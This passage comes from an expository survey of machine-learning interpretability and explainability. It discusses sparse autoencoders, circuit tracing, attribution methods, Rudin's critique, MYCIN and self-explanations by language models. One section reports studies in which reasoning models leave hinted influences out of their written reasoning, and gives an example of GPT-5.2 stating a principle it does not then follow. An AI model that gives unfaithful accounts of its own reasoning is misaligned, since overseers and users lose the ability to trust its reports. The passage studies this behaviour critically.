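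It is still post-hoc in the sense used here. Researchers start with a trained model and usually train a second model on its activations, the numbers its units produce. They can delete the second model without changing the first model's output. Deleting the concept layer in Steerling-8B would change the output, because that layer helps compute every token.

The best-known tool is the *sparse autoencoder*. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction, a particular pattern across many units. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d_j and rewrites the activations x as

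x ≈ Σ z_j d_j,

where most of the values z_j are zero for any given piece of text. Training reduces the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the size of the z_j. Researchers, or another language model, then look at the texts that make a particular z_j large and give it a name. That name is an interpretation, and it can be wrong even when the approximation is good.

*Circuit tracing* also follows how such features affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a set of features to imitate the main processing units inside each layer of an 18-layer language model. They then replaced the original units with these imitations to make a *replacement model*, a surrogate fitted part by part. The largest version predicted the same next token as the original model on 50 percent of the test prompts. The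 test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, which excluded the easiest tokens, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

To study one prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up for whatever the imitations missed. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how the model draws on earlier words. The output then matches the original exactly because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error terms absorb everything the features fail to capture. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right.

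In one example, the model completes the acronym for an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, after seeing the letter "N". The resulting graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from those features to "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues typically remove nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20 percent. The graphs also don't show why the model paid attention to particular words.

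The replacement model may produce the right token in a different way from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside the original model and compared the effects with those the graph implied. The effects were generally similar in kind, with some deviations. This comparison is better evidence than matching outputs because it tests the original model's mechanism directly.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also warns against judging such tools only by how well they copy individual layers. A replacement model that explains the original's behaviour should produce that behaviour unaided, and the 50 percent figure measures something close to this. Another measure is the *replacement score*, the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features, not error terms. The design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored a modest 0.04 higher than a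 simpler one across 100 prompts.

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds may not be the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones autoencoders found. In the more realistic of two settings, four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Three found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of which were the most frequent ones, and the fourth found 43 percent.

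They then turned to real language models, whose true features nobody knows, and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed or restricted some parts at random values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic rating of interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
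| Targeted editing of the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An interpretability rating of 0.90 means much less if a partly random dictionary gets 0.87. But the comparison doesn't prove that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, because in one of the partly random versions each direction could still turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room for real learning.

### When methods disagree

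Post-hoc methods often explain the same prediction differently. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, the attributions of +0.05 and −0.10 for income differ because they use different references. Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct, since each follows from its own mathematical assumptions. They want researchers to report those assumptions, and offer a ten-item checklist.

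That answer does not account for random error, because two runs of LIME with the same settings can disagree even though they share every assumption. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, separated the two sources of disagreement by grouping a continuous feature, age, into bands while keeping the classifier fixed. Patel also reran each method unchanged to measure how much its results varied by chance. The change in the Shapley attribution for age exceeded chance variation in all six planned conditions. The change in the LIME attribution did so in only two, partly because LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found LIME less stable than SHAP in a different setting.

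The changes in Shapley attribution seldom came with a change in the decision. Depending on the condition, 45 to 94 percent of cases had a large change in attribution but kept the same predicted class. After a routine change in how it records applicants' age, a bank could thus give them different reasons for the same decisions.

Attributions can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies one attribution method to different types of model whose predictions agree, and finds different attributions. In the loan example, the network and its closest additive model are such a pair. With the neighbour as the reference, income gets −0.10 in the network and +0.05 in the additive model. This disagreement is useful because the two models do use income differently.

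An analyst should therefore settle the question, the reference and the neighbourhood before choosing a method. If two methods meant to compute the same quantity still disagree, at least one result is inaccurate. Choosing the best-sounding explanation from several would make the result depend on the analyst's preferences.

### Rudin's redundancy argument

Rudin (2018) raises an objection that would apply even to a method that always gave the same answer. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, an early version of the 2019 paper that defends readable models, she writes that "Explanations must be wrong". By an explanation she means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does. If this model matched the original perfectly, it could replace the original; otherwise, it misrepresents the original somewhere. An explanation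 model that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent, and people who can't tell which cases those are cannot trust it.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* uses the same reasoning in its definitions. If a second model is completely faithful to the original, the original was never really a black box, so any other second model is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown".

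This is a strong argument against presenting a surrogate as a description of the whole network. But it applies only to explanations that are models covering every input, and many aren't. For example, the analyst found that removing the missed payments raises this applicant's score from 0.3 to 0.8. That finding is exactly true, but it cannot replace the network because it gives no score for anyone else. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes post-hoc explanations in general as approximations of a system's outputs, but the analyst's comparison isn't an approximation, because it uses the network's actual outputs from two runs.

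A local surrogate can match the network perfectly on a hundred applications and be useless for the rest. Even where it is imperfect, the bank can run both the surrogate and the network on a particular application and see whether they agree. Only people without access to the network cannot identify the 10 percent of cases in which the two differ. Applicants lack this access, so they have to rely on the bank or an auditor to check.

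Rudin's better objection is that partial explanations may leave out what matters. A heatmap can show which parts of a picture a network uses without showing how it uses them. In her example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a picture of a dog. The refused applicant has a similar problem if the letter only lists income and missed payments as important, without showing whether each one raised or lowered the score.

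Rudin's most serious point is that two models can agree on nearly every output and still use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, apart from the correlation of race with age and criminal history. High fidelity to a model's outputs therefore doesn't establish faithfulness to how it computes them, and checking the outputs case by case would not have settled the dispute. Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Much of what post-hoc methods produce would still be useful as a summary, even where it doesn't describe the model's mechanism.

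Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts that most post-hoc accounts are approximate but argues that they can still produce knowledge. Scientists regularly learn from models that simplify reality, as long as they know where the simplification stops being reliable. Oh calls this *bounded factivity*, or truth within openly stated limits. A readable model is itself a simplification of the world, so Oh sees no difference in principle between accepting one and accepting a simplified account of a complex model.

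The main example is Klein and colleagues' study of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Post-hoc analysis suggested that their best model relied on nerve structures and on two cell types other than the insulin-producing cells researchers usually focus on. It also highlighted fat cells near the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distance between these clusters and fat cells, and found that it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

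This example supports using post-hoc methods as a source of ideas. The researchers checked the finding against the tissue, so it would stand even if the analysis had misdescribed the model. The refused applicant has nothing comparable to check the letter against. The letter is about why the network gave a score of 0.3, so it is wrong if it misdescribes the network. Oh's comparison also overlooks that a surrogate can be wrong about the reason for the refusal as well as about the applicant. A readable model can be wrong about the applicant, but its rule is still the actual reason for the refusal.

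Oh limits the defence to scientific uses of accessible models, and acknowledges that it rests mainly on one case study and offers no measurable criterion for how approximate an explanation may be. A bank can set such a criterion for a particular purpose. It needs one accurate comparison to tell an applicant whether a clean record would have reversed the refusal, but it would need far more than a local explanation to assure an auditor that the network never uses race or a proxy for it.

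### What one explanation reveals about other cases

People rarely want an explanation only for the case in front of them. An applicant, for example, also hopes to learn what would happen with a slightly different application. Günther and colleagues, in work that first appeared in 2025, study when explanations make this possible.

Suppose the recipient knows only that the model belongs to some class F, such as decision trees with at most five levels. Learning the score of application x₀ rules out every model in F that gives a different score. The models that remain form the set F_predict. Learning the explanation as well leaves a smaller or equal set, F_explain. The explanation is *informative* if, for a random sample S of other applications,

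Pr(F_explain|_S ⊊ F_predict|_S) > 0.

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out a set of scores for the sampled applications that was still possible when the recipient knew only the score of x₀.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the score changes with each feature) | All differentiable functions | Functions with limits on the gradient and on how fast it changes |
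| Shapley attribution (interventional) | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor (a rule, with the share of matching cases that get the same decision) | Trees of any depth, if the share is below 100 percent | Trees with a known maximum depth, or any tree if the share is 100 percent |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions | Trees with a known maximum depth |
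| Strong counterfactual | – | All of these trees and functions |

The proofs rely on the flexibility of complex models. A Shapley attribution depends only on the overall average and on cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each of the other sampled applicants in its own tiny region and give them any scores without affecting the attribution. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that anchors don't overlap.

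The theorems apply to tabular data and assume that the features vary continuously and that every combination of values can occur. The loan table has only two values per feature, so applicants share values and an attribution can rule something out. Suppose the applicant knows the score of 0.3, the reference score of 0.6 and the attributions of +0.05 and −0.35. Then a high earner with a clean record must score 0.4 more than an average earner with missed payments. But the following two models both satisfy this condition and produce the same attributions.

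| Income | Missed payments | The bank's network | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| High | None | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Average | Some | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| High | Some | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With an average income, the applicant would have scored higher in the bank's network but lower in the other model. The explanation is informative, but it doesn't answer the applicant's question. Günther and colleagues likewise regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

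Their standard is also strict, because it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Ordinary testing gives weaker but still valuable knowledge. If the one-rule tree disagrees with the network on 80 of 1,000 randomly chosen applications, the disagreement rate among all similar applications is probably between 6 and 10 percent, however complicated the network is. Günther and colleagues leave statistical arguments like this to future work, and say that uninformative explanations may still be good enough for finding bugs or exploring data.

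For decisions with higher stakes, Günther and colleagues recommend adding information about how simple or stable the model is. Suppose the bank can guarantee that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per unit of distance between applications. An applicant given a counterfactual with a score of 0.8 then knows that every application within three units of it would also pass, since none can score below 0.5. Such a guarantee is hard to obtain for a large network after training, so what an analyst can learn then depends partly on whether the designers chose beforehand to build one in. Serrurier and colleagues, whom Günther and colleagues cite, train neural networks with a limit of this kind.

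## Explainable systems, which account for their own output

Explainable systems differ from post-hoc interpretable ones in who, or what, produces the explanation. With post-hoc methods, an analyst has to choose the question, run the analysis and write to the applicant. An explainable system does all of this automatically, so the applicant gets a reason along with the refusal.

### Four types of system and a doctor

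Doran and colleagues divide systems into four types, which differ mainly in how much of the explaining they leave to the user.

| Type | What the user gets | Who works out the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | The output alone | Nobody |
| Interpretable | The mathematical route from input to output | The user, by studying it |
| Comprehensible | The output with *symbols*, such as words or pictures | The user, by relating the symbols to the output |
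| Truly explainable | The output with a finished line of reasoning | The system |

A comprehensible system can still be opaque inside. Suppose a program labels a photograph "factory" and also prints the names of objects it has found there. The label will make sense to a user who knows that factories often contain such objects, but the user has to make that connection because the program doesn't state it. Comprehensibility is a matter of degree because some users find the connection harder to make than others.

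Doran and colleagues use a doctor as an example. Most patients see a doctor as a kind of black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. She tells them a few high-level findings without describing how the tests work, so for them she resembles a comprehensible system. She can take other doctors through the technical steps from the symptoms and results to the diagnosis. They can check each step, so for them she resembles an interpretable system. She may also leave out worrying details that don't affect the treatment when talking to a patient, which is one reason why Doran and colleagues don't require explanations to be complete.

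For a truly explainable system, they suggest adding a *reasoning engine*, a program that would combine the symbols with stored knowledge about how concepts are related and deduce how the symbols support the output. In the factory example, it would state the connection that the user previously had to make. However, such a deduction can be sound and still miss the real cause of the output. If the system had recognised the factory from a caption in the corner of the photograph, the engine would still produce a convincing argument about machinery.

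*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) gives a broader definition, building on the work of Ciatto and colleagues. A system S is explainable to A if S produces details or reasons about its functioning and outputs, and A can assign meaning to them. For instance, S may have an explainer component that produces reasons, which A then interprets. At the bank, the explainer could be the program that writes the letters, the reasons could be the letter, and A could be the applicant. The same letter could make the system explainable to a lawyer but not to the applicant.

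This definition doesn't specify where E gets its reasons. Suppose two versions of E both write, "The missed payments were decisive, and you would have got the loan without them." One version reruns the network without the missed payments, finds that the score rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and fills in a template. The other is a language model that sees only the application and the refusal, and gives a reason that usually explains refusals. Both letters are true here, but if the network had refused the loan for an unusual reason, only the first version could have detected that the missed payments weren't decisive.

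### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, is the clearest early example of a system that took its explanations from its own computation. It helped doctors identify the organism behind an infection and choose a treatment, using if–then rules that experts supplied. Under one rule, a round shape and a negative result on a staining test are strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that an organism is the bacterium *Neisseria*.

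According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. When the program asked a question, a programmer could type RULE to see the rule that had prompted it, written in the programming language LISP. The team realised that doctors could use this information if it were in English. They wrote a translator, later changed the command to WHY, and added a second command, HOW. Almost ten years later, a survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for a program that gives medical advice.

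Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor can investigate the question as follows:

1. WHY brings up Rule 037, which MYCIN is using to find the organism's category. The screen lists three conditions that already hold and one that is still open. If the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.
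2. A second WHY moves up one level. MYCIN needs the category to identify the organism, and will use Rule 003 to do so.
3. HOW, followed by the number of a condition, shows where that condition came from. The doctor asks about the organism's need for oxygen, and MYCIN cites Rule 027.
4. The doctor asks the same about the staining result. MYCIN answers that the doctor supplied it, in reply to question 11.

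MYCIN could answer WHY and HOW questions because it kept a record of every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. It moved up this record towards the main goal to answer WHY, and down it to answer HOW. The experts' rules used only 60 basic components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule automatically. The doctor read a translation of the rule that MYCIN was applying. If an expert edited the rule, both the diagnosis and the explanation could change.

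MYCIN's explanations of how it chose its rules had a weaker connection to the computation. They came from separate routines, which Scott and colleagues wrote with built-in knowledge of the *interpreter*, the part of the program that selects and applies the rules. These routines did not read the interpreter's code, so the explanations could have become wrong if a programmer changed the interpreter but forgot to update the routines.

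An explanation may state a system's rules accurately and still leave out the reason a person wants. Clancey found this when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule says not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can blacken permanent teeth, but the rule includes neither fact, so MYCIN could not explain why the rule made sense. MYCIN also tried the rules for each goal in the order in which people had entered them, which a student could have mistaken for a medical strategy.

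A similar problem could arise with the bank's three-rule policy, which first refuses anyone with missed payments and then anyone whose oldest account is less than a year old. Suppose an applicant has missed payments and their oldest account is six months old. The software stops at the first rule, and the letter faithfully reports that rule. But the applicant would have been refused under the second rule even without the missed payments. A record of the computation shows which rule the software used, but it doesn't always show what would have changed the result.

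Čyras and colleagues note that later expert systems were meant to explain their strategy as well as their rules. They also warn that using symbols is hardly enough to make modern reasoning systems explainable. Some have interpretable parts but workings that are still difficult to explain.

### A language model asked for its reasons

A language model can discuss its decisions much more flexibly than MYCIN could. It can give reasons in everyday language, rephrase them and answer follow-up questions, and Kim and colleagues hope it could also teach users about itself over many turns. But it has no equivalent of MYCIN's record of rules to consult. When someone asks for a reason, the model generates the answer token by token, like any other text. The answer may draw on the same internal processing as the decision, or it may only resemble the reasons people give for similar decisions. Zhong points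 out that a readable rationale doesn't necessarily reveal the actual decision process.

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it can omit things that influenced the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for such omissions that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the same year. The test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model gives the hinted answer only when the hint is present, the hint mattered, and a faithful account should mention it. Chen and colleagues found that models failed to mention hints that had been critical to their answers.

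This is good evidence of a particular kind of omission, but a model that mentions the hint may still misreport everything else. The test also becomes less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models follow such hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to check. If a model ignored every hint, the test could not detect any unreliability in its other explanations.

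### Do the reasons predict what the model will do?

Mayne and colleagues therefore test, without tricking the model, whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. It should help if it reveals how the model decides. For example, if the main reason a model gives for its assessment of a patient's risk is age, the assessment should often change when the age changes.

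They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Each observer saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

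where NSG stands for *normalized simulatability gain*. If observers are right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 85 percent with them, the NSG is 0.05/0.20, or 25 percent. In other words, the explanations have removed a quarter of the errors.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11 and 37 percent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help human observers, though the size of the benefit depends on how researchers construct the second case.

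However, averages can hide bad failures. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

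Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers contain information about the model that another model could not provide. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
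| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations helped observers more than another model's did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. This self-knowledge seems to be real but to contribute little, since the other model's explanations provided about 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Most of what observers learned could thus have come from any capable model that gave the same answer, perhaps because such models often decide in similar ways.

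Some of the remaining errors arise because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, not because of flaws in the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 77.8 percent. The measured value was 35.6 percent, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

This test also has a more basic limit, because it compares explanations with a system's behaviour, not with the computation that produces that behaviour. Rudin's objection to the analysis of COMPAS applies here too, since an explanation can predict outputs well and still identify the wrong features. A high NSG shows that an explanation helps predict the system's outputs, but it is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful.

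*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models for a more specific claim, a change to the input that should reverse their own prediction, and tests whether it does. It separately measures how small the change is and how much it overlaps with the evidence that people marked as relevant. The overlap needs its own measurement because language models, which learn from human writing, can easily produce a reason that people find sensible even if it played no part in the decision.

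### Training models to describe themselves

Training might help models explain themselves more reliably. Li and colleagues asked the language model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. This gave them a correct explanation for each question, for example that the answer would change to B without the hint. They trained the model on these explanations and tested it on new questions. In a second task, the model had to predict the effect of replacing some of its activations.

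The table shows how often each explainer correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change and what the new answer would be.

| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

The untrained model predicted that its answer would change only 8.6 percent of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed. Its score is less extreme on the predicted answer alone, which was right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent after training. Training made a large difference by either measure. A different model could also learn much of the task of explaining Qwen, but Qwen itself learned it better.

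However, the trained Qwen was explaining the original model, not itself. The researchers compared its explanations with the original model's behaviour, and training may have changed how Qwen answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and advise checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, investigated what happens when a model's behaviour changes during training. They again trained Qwen3-8B to explain its original behaviour, while penalising departures from it. The model's answers still shifted somewhat, so some of the explanations it had learned from no longer described it correctly. The researchers then examined the cases in which the old and new behaviour required different explanations.

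| Task | Explanations that matched the new behaviour |
|---|---|
| Answering questions with a hint | 79% |
| Judging people's conduct in stories from Reddit | 82% |
| Deciding whether to refuse a request | 63% |

This is surprising because the researchers had trained the model only on explanations of its old behaviour. In another experiment, they replaced all of these with explanations of Llama's behaviour, which were correct for Qwen only 53 percent of the time. Qwen still learned to describe itself better than it described Llama, although its accuracy about itself was 69 percent instead of 88 percent.

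The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty for changes in behaviour. In a test with artificially altered explanations, it appeared when at least 70 percent of the explanations matched the model's current behaviour and collapsed when 60 percent or fewer did.

Guo and colleagues also looked for a mechanism shared by the model's answers and explanations. They replaced activations at many points inside the model and measured the effects on both. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the answers and explanations rely on much of the same processing. Some correlation is expected because both depend on reading the same question. A comparison with the model without the penalty is better evidence, since its explanations did not track its new behaviour and the correlation was only 0.53.

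This is the closest any of these experiments comes to MYCIN, which used the same rule to reach a conclusion and to explain it. MYCIN's designers built in that connection, whereas here it developed during training and was far from perfect. Guo and colleagues also stress that their setting is narrow. They trained and tested each model on one kind of task, with explanations about one specified part of the input. A bank could not assume that a model trained to report the effect of hints would also report the effect of an applicant's postcode.

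*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes earlier findings on the faithfulness of self-explanations as mixed to negative, but reports that reinforcement learning helps models describe themselves on a wider range of tasks. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make decisions long before they could faithfully report how they made them, and the ability to report then emerged sharply. Before that, a model's good decisions would not have been evidence that its explanations were faithful.

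### Does faithfulness belong in the definition?

An account can be easy to understand without being faithful, or the reverse. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures was clear, but the model did not follow it in the next case. A printout of the bank's 12,301 parameters would be faithful but useless to the applicant. Researchers disagree about whether a system needs both qualities to count as explainable.

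One reason to require both is that people act on explanations. An applicant who spends a year correcting the wrong problem because of a false explanation would have been better off without one. An auditor who relies on false reasons may approve a bank that discriminates. Čyras and colleagues quote Hansen and Rieger, who include *completeness* as well as interpretability in explainability, meaning that the explanation is a close enough approximation for someone to audit it. This requirement also prevents a vendor from calling a system explainable just for attaching a fluent, invented reason to every decision.

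Zhong defines explainability as the capacity to construct an account of a system's output, and prefers to keep it distinct from the account's fidelity and its benefit to the user. Explainability doesn't guarantee either of these, so they need separate evaluation.

The experiments support this choice, because faithfulness varies with the subject. Across the models that Mayne and colleagues tested, explanations removed on average 42.8 percent of the observers' errors on diabetes cases but only 6 percent on moral dilemmas. If the definition required faithfulness, the same model might be explainable for one subject but not the other. Retraining could also change whether the model counts as explainable without visibly changing its explanations. Someone would also have to decide how close an approximation is close enough, which depends on what the explanation is for.

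An evaluator has to ask people questions to find out whether they understand an explanation, and needs access to the model to find out whether the explanation is faithful. If a single label covered both properties, readers also could not tell which of these tests a vendor had carried out.

Measuring faithfulness separately is therefore better, as long as nobody treats the word "explainable" as evidence of it. Before buying software that writes refusal letters, the bank could ask the vendor for two results. For the first, the vendor would show the letters to applicants and ask which changes, according to the letter, would have secured the loan. For the second, it would make those changes to the applications, rerun the network and count how often the network approved the loan. If applicants understood 95 percent of the letters but only 60 percent of the letters were right, the system would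 be explainable, but the bank should not use it.

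## How the three classes relate

The three classes overlap. A loan officer can follow the bank's three-rule policy without help, so the policy is interpretable. If the bank's software also shows each refused applicant which rule caused the refusal, the system is explainable as well. An analyst can run the policy on old applications and count how many refusals each rule causes, which is a post-hoc analysis of the same policy.

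A model can be designed to be readable and also be analysed once it is finished, but researchers often treat these as rival approaches. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes them as two paradigms with opposed beliefs. One side thinks that people can explain only models designed to be explained, and the other thinks that people can explain black boxes too. The paper also describes newer approaches that combine design with later analysis, such as training a model so that later explanations of it are faithful.

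### Three tests and five systems

It is easier to ask three separate questions than to force a system into one class:

1. The mechanism test: can a stated reader follow the mechanism that actually produced the output?
2. The analysis test: does the information come from an additional analysis of the trained model?
3. The account test: does the system itself give a recipient an account that the recipient can understand?

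A system that passes the mechanism test is interpretable to that reader. One that passes the analysis test is post-hoc interpretable if the reader can use the result, and one that passes the account test is explainable to that recipient.

| System | Mechanism test | Analysis test | Account test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-rule policy | Yes, for a loan officer | No, if the officer just reads the rules | Only if the software sends the deciding rule |
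| Tree with 10,000 leaves | Yes for one decision, no for the whole tree | No for a path someone reads, yes for a summary a program computes | Only if the software puts the path into words |
| Network with Shapley attributions | No | Yes | Only if the software turns the numbers into a clear letter |
| Concept bottleneck | Only for the last step | No, if the analyst just reads the concept values and weights | Only if the software sends the main concepts in words |
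| Language model that states reasons | No | No, because the model generates the reasons itself | Yes, for anyone who understands them |

The account test depends mostly on the software around the model. The bank could attach a letter-writing program to any of the first four models without changing its parameters, and the system would then be explainable to applicants who understood the letters. The network would pass both the analysis test and the account test with such a program, although nobody could follow how it computes a score.

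Several of the answers also depend on the reader. The three-rule policy fails the mechanism test for a loan officer who sees it only as program code. An attribution of −0.35 is useful to the analyst and probably meaningless to the applicant. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that common definitions of a readable model assume a reader without saying who. These definitions often work only for engineers and domain experts, and a model they can read may still confuse everyone else.

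The large tree can change class even for the same reader. Sokol and Vogt call such a tree transparent but no longer interpretable, and suggest processing its structure to get something short enough to read. For example, a program can find two neighbouring leaves, one for refusal and one for acceptance, that differ only in the answer to the last question. If that question is whether the oldest account is at least a year old, the program can show a refused applicant that the same application would have passed with an older account. This explanation requires additional analysis, but it is exactly true of the tree because it comes from the tree's own questions. Sokol and Vogt therefore think the source of an explanation matters more than whether it was produced before or after training. They call an explanation *endogenous* if it comes directly from a transparent model and uses the same features,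 and *exogenous* if it comes from a separate model, such as a surrogate, or uses a different representation of the data.

The concept bottleneck only partly passes the mechanism test, as do many other models built to be readable. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of an older kind of language model that computes a weighted sum, with one weight for each position in the text. The weights are easy to read, so people mistook them for the importance of each word. An opaque network has already mixed information from different words by the time the model applies the weights, so a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that the word at that position was important. Madsen and colleagues also describe models that assemble a readable program from parts with names such as "filter" and "find", where each part is itself a black box that may not do what its name suggests.

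Some systems partly pass more than one test. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) presents DCEF, a system that judges the credibility of web domains. The researchers concede that DCEF may not be fully interpretable at the parameter level, but argue that it still provides insight, because every intermediate module gives a justification and the last step is a decision tree. Because of the tree, DCEF partly passes the mechanism test. Whether it passes the account test is unknown, because the researchers chose not to evaluate the quality of the justifications.

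The language model is harder to classify if it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each new token depends on the text so far, so changing the reasoning can change the answer. In that sense, the reasoning is part of the mechanism. Gambhir and colleagues accordingly list written reasoning among the methods that build interpretability into a model, though they warn that it may not faithfully reflect the computation. The model still fails the mechanism test, because a reader can follow the words but not how the model uses them.

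### Are interpretable systems explainable by default?

Some researchers think a readable model is already explainable. In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) define an explainable model as one that can provide explanations without extra computation. Small decision trees and rule-based systems meet this definition as they are, but a deep network needs an added explanation module. They regard interpretability as a static property of the learned model and explainability as a dynamic one that concerns the reasons for a particular prediction.

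This works for the simplest question, which rule led to the refusal, because the policy has already identified the rule and the software only has to report it. But the deciding rule doesn't show whether the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payments, because the second rule might have led to a refusal too. Zhong makes the same point about readable models in general: a person can see a model's structure and still not have the answer to a contrastive question. To provide that answer, someone has to identify the alternative, record what the model does with it and tell the recipient.

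Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, lists other things that people cannot learn just by reading a model, such as which training examples influenced it most and the relative importance of each feature. He illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that give almost the same regression line but look very different when plotted, so someone who sees only the line can't tell which dataset it came from.

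Reading the lending policy also doesn't reveal whether the rule about missed payments causes most refusals or hardly any, since that depends on who applies. An auditor can see that the policy never uses the applicant's age. But young people are less likely to have the year-old account that the second rule requires, and the auditor needs data on real applicants to find out how many of them it excludes. Leblanc likewise argues that reading a model is not enough to certify that it is fair, because harmless-looking features can carry information about sensitive ones.

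The claim is therefore true in a weak sense. Anyone who can follow a system's mechanism has accurate material for explaining it and needs no surrogate. But a system that only prints "refused" explains nothing to the applicant, even if the bank can read its rules.

### Are explainable systems interpretable by default?

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) makes the opposite claim: "Explainable models are interpretable by default, but the reverse is not always true." The network with a letter-writing program seems to be a counterexample, because applicants can understand the letters even though nobody can follow the network.

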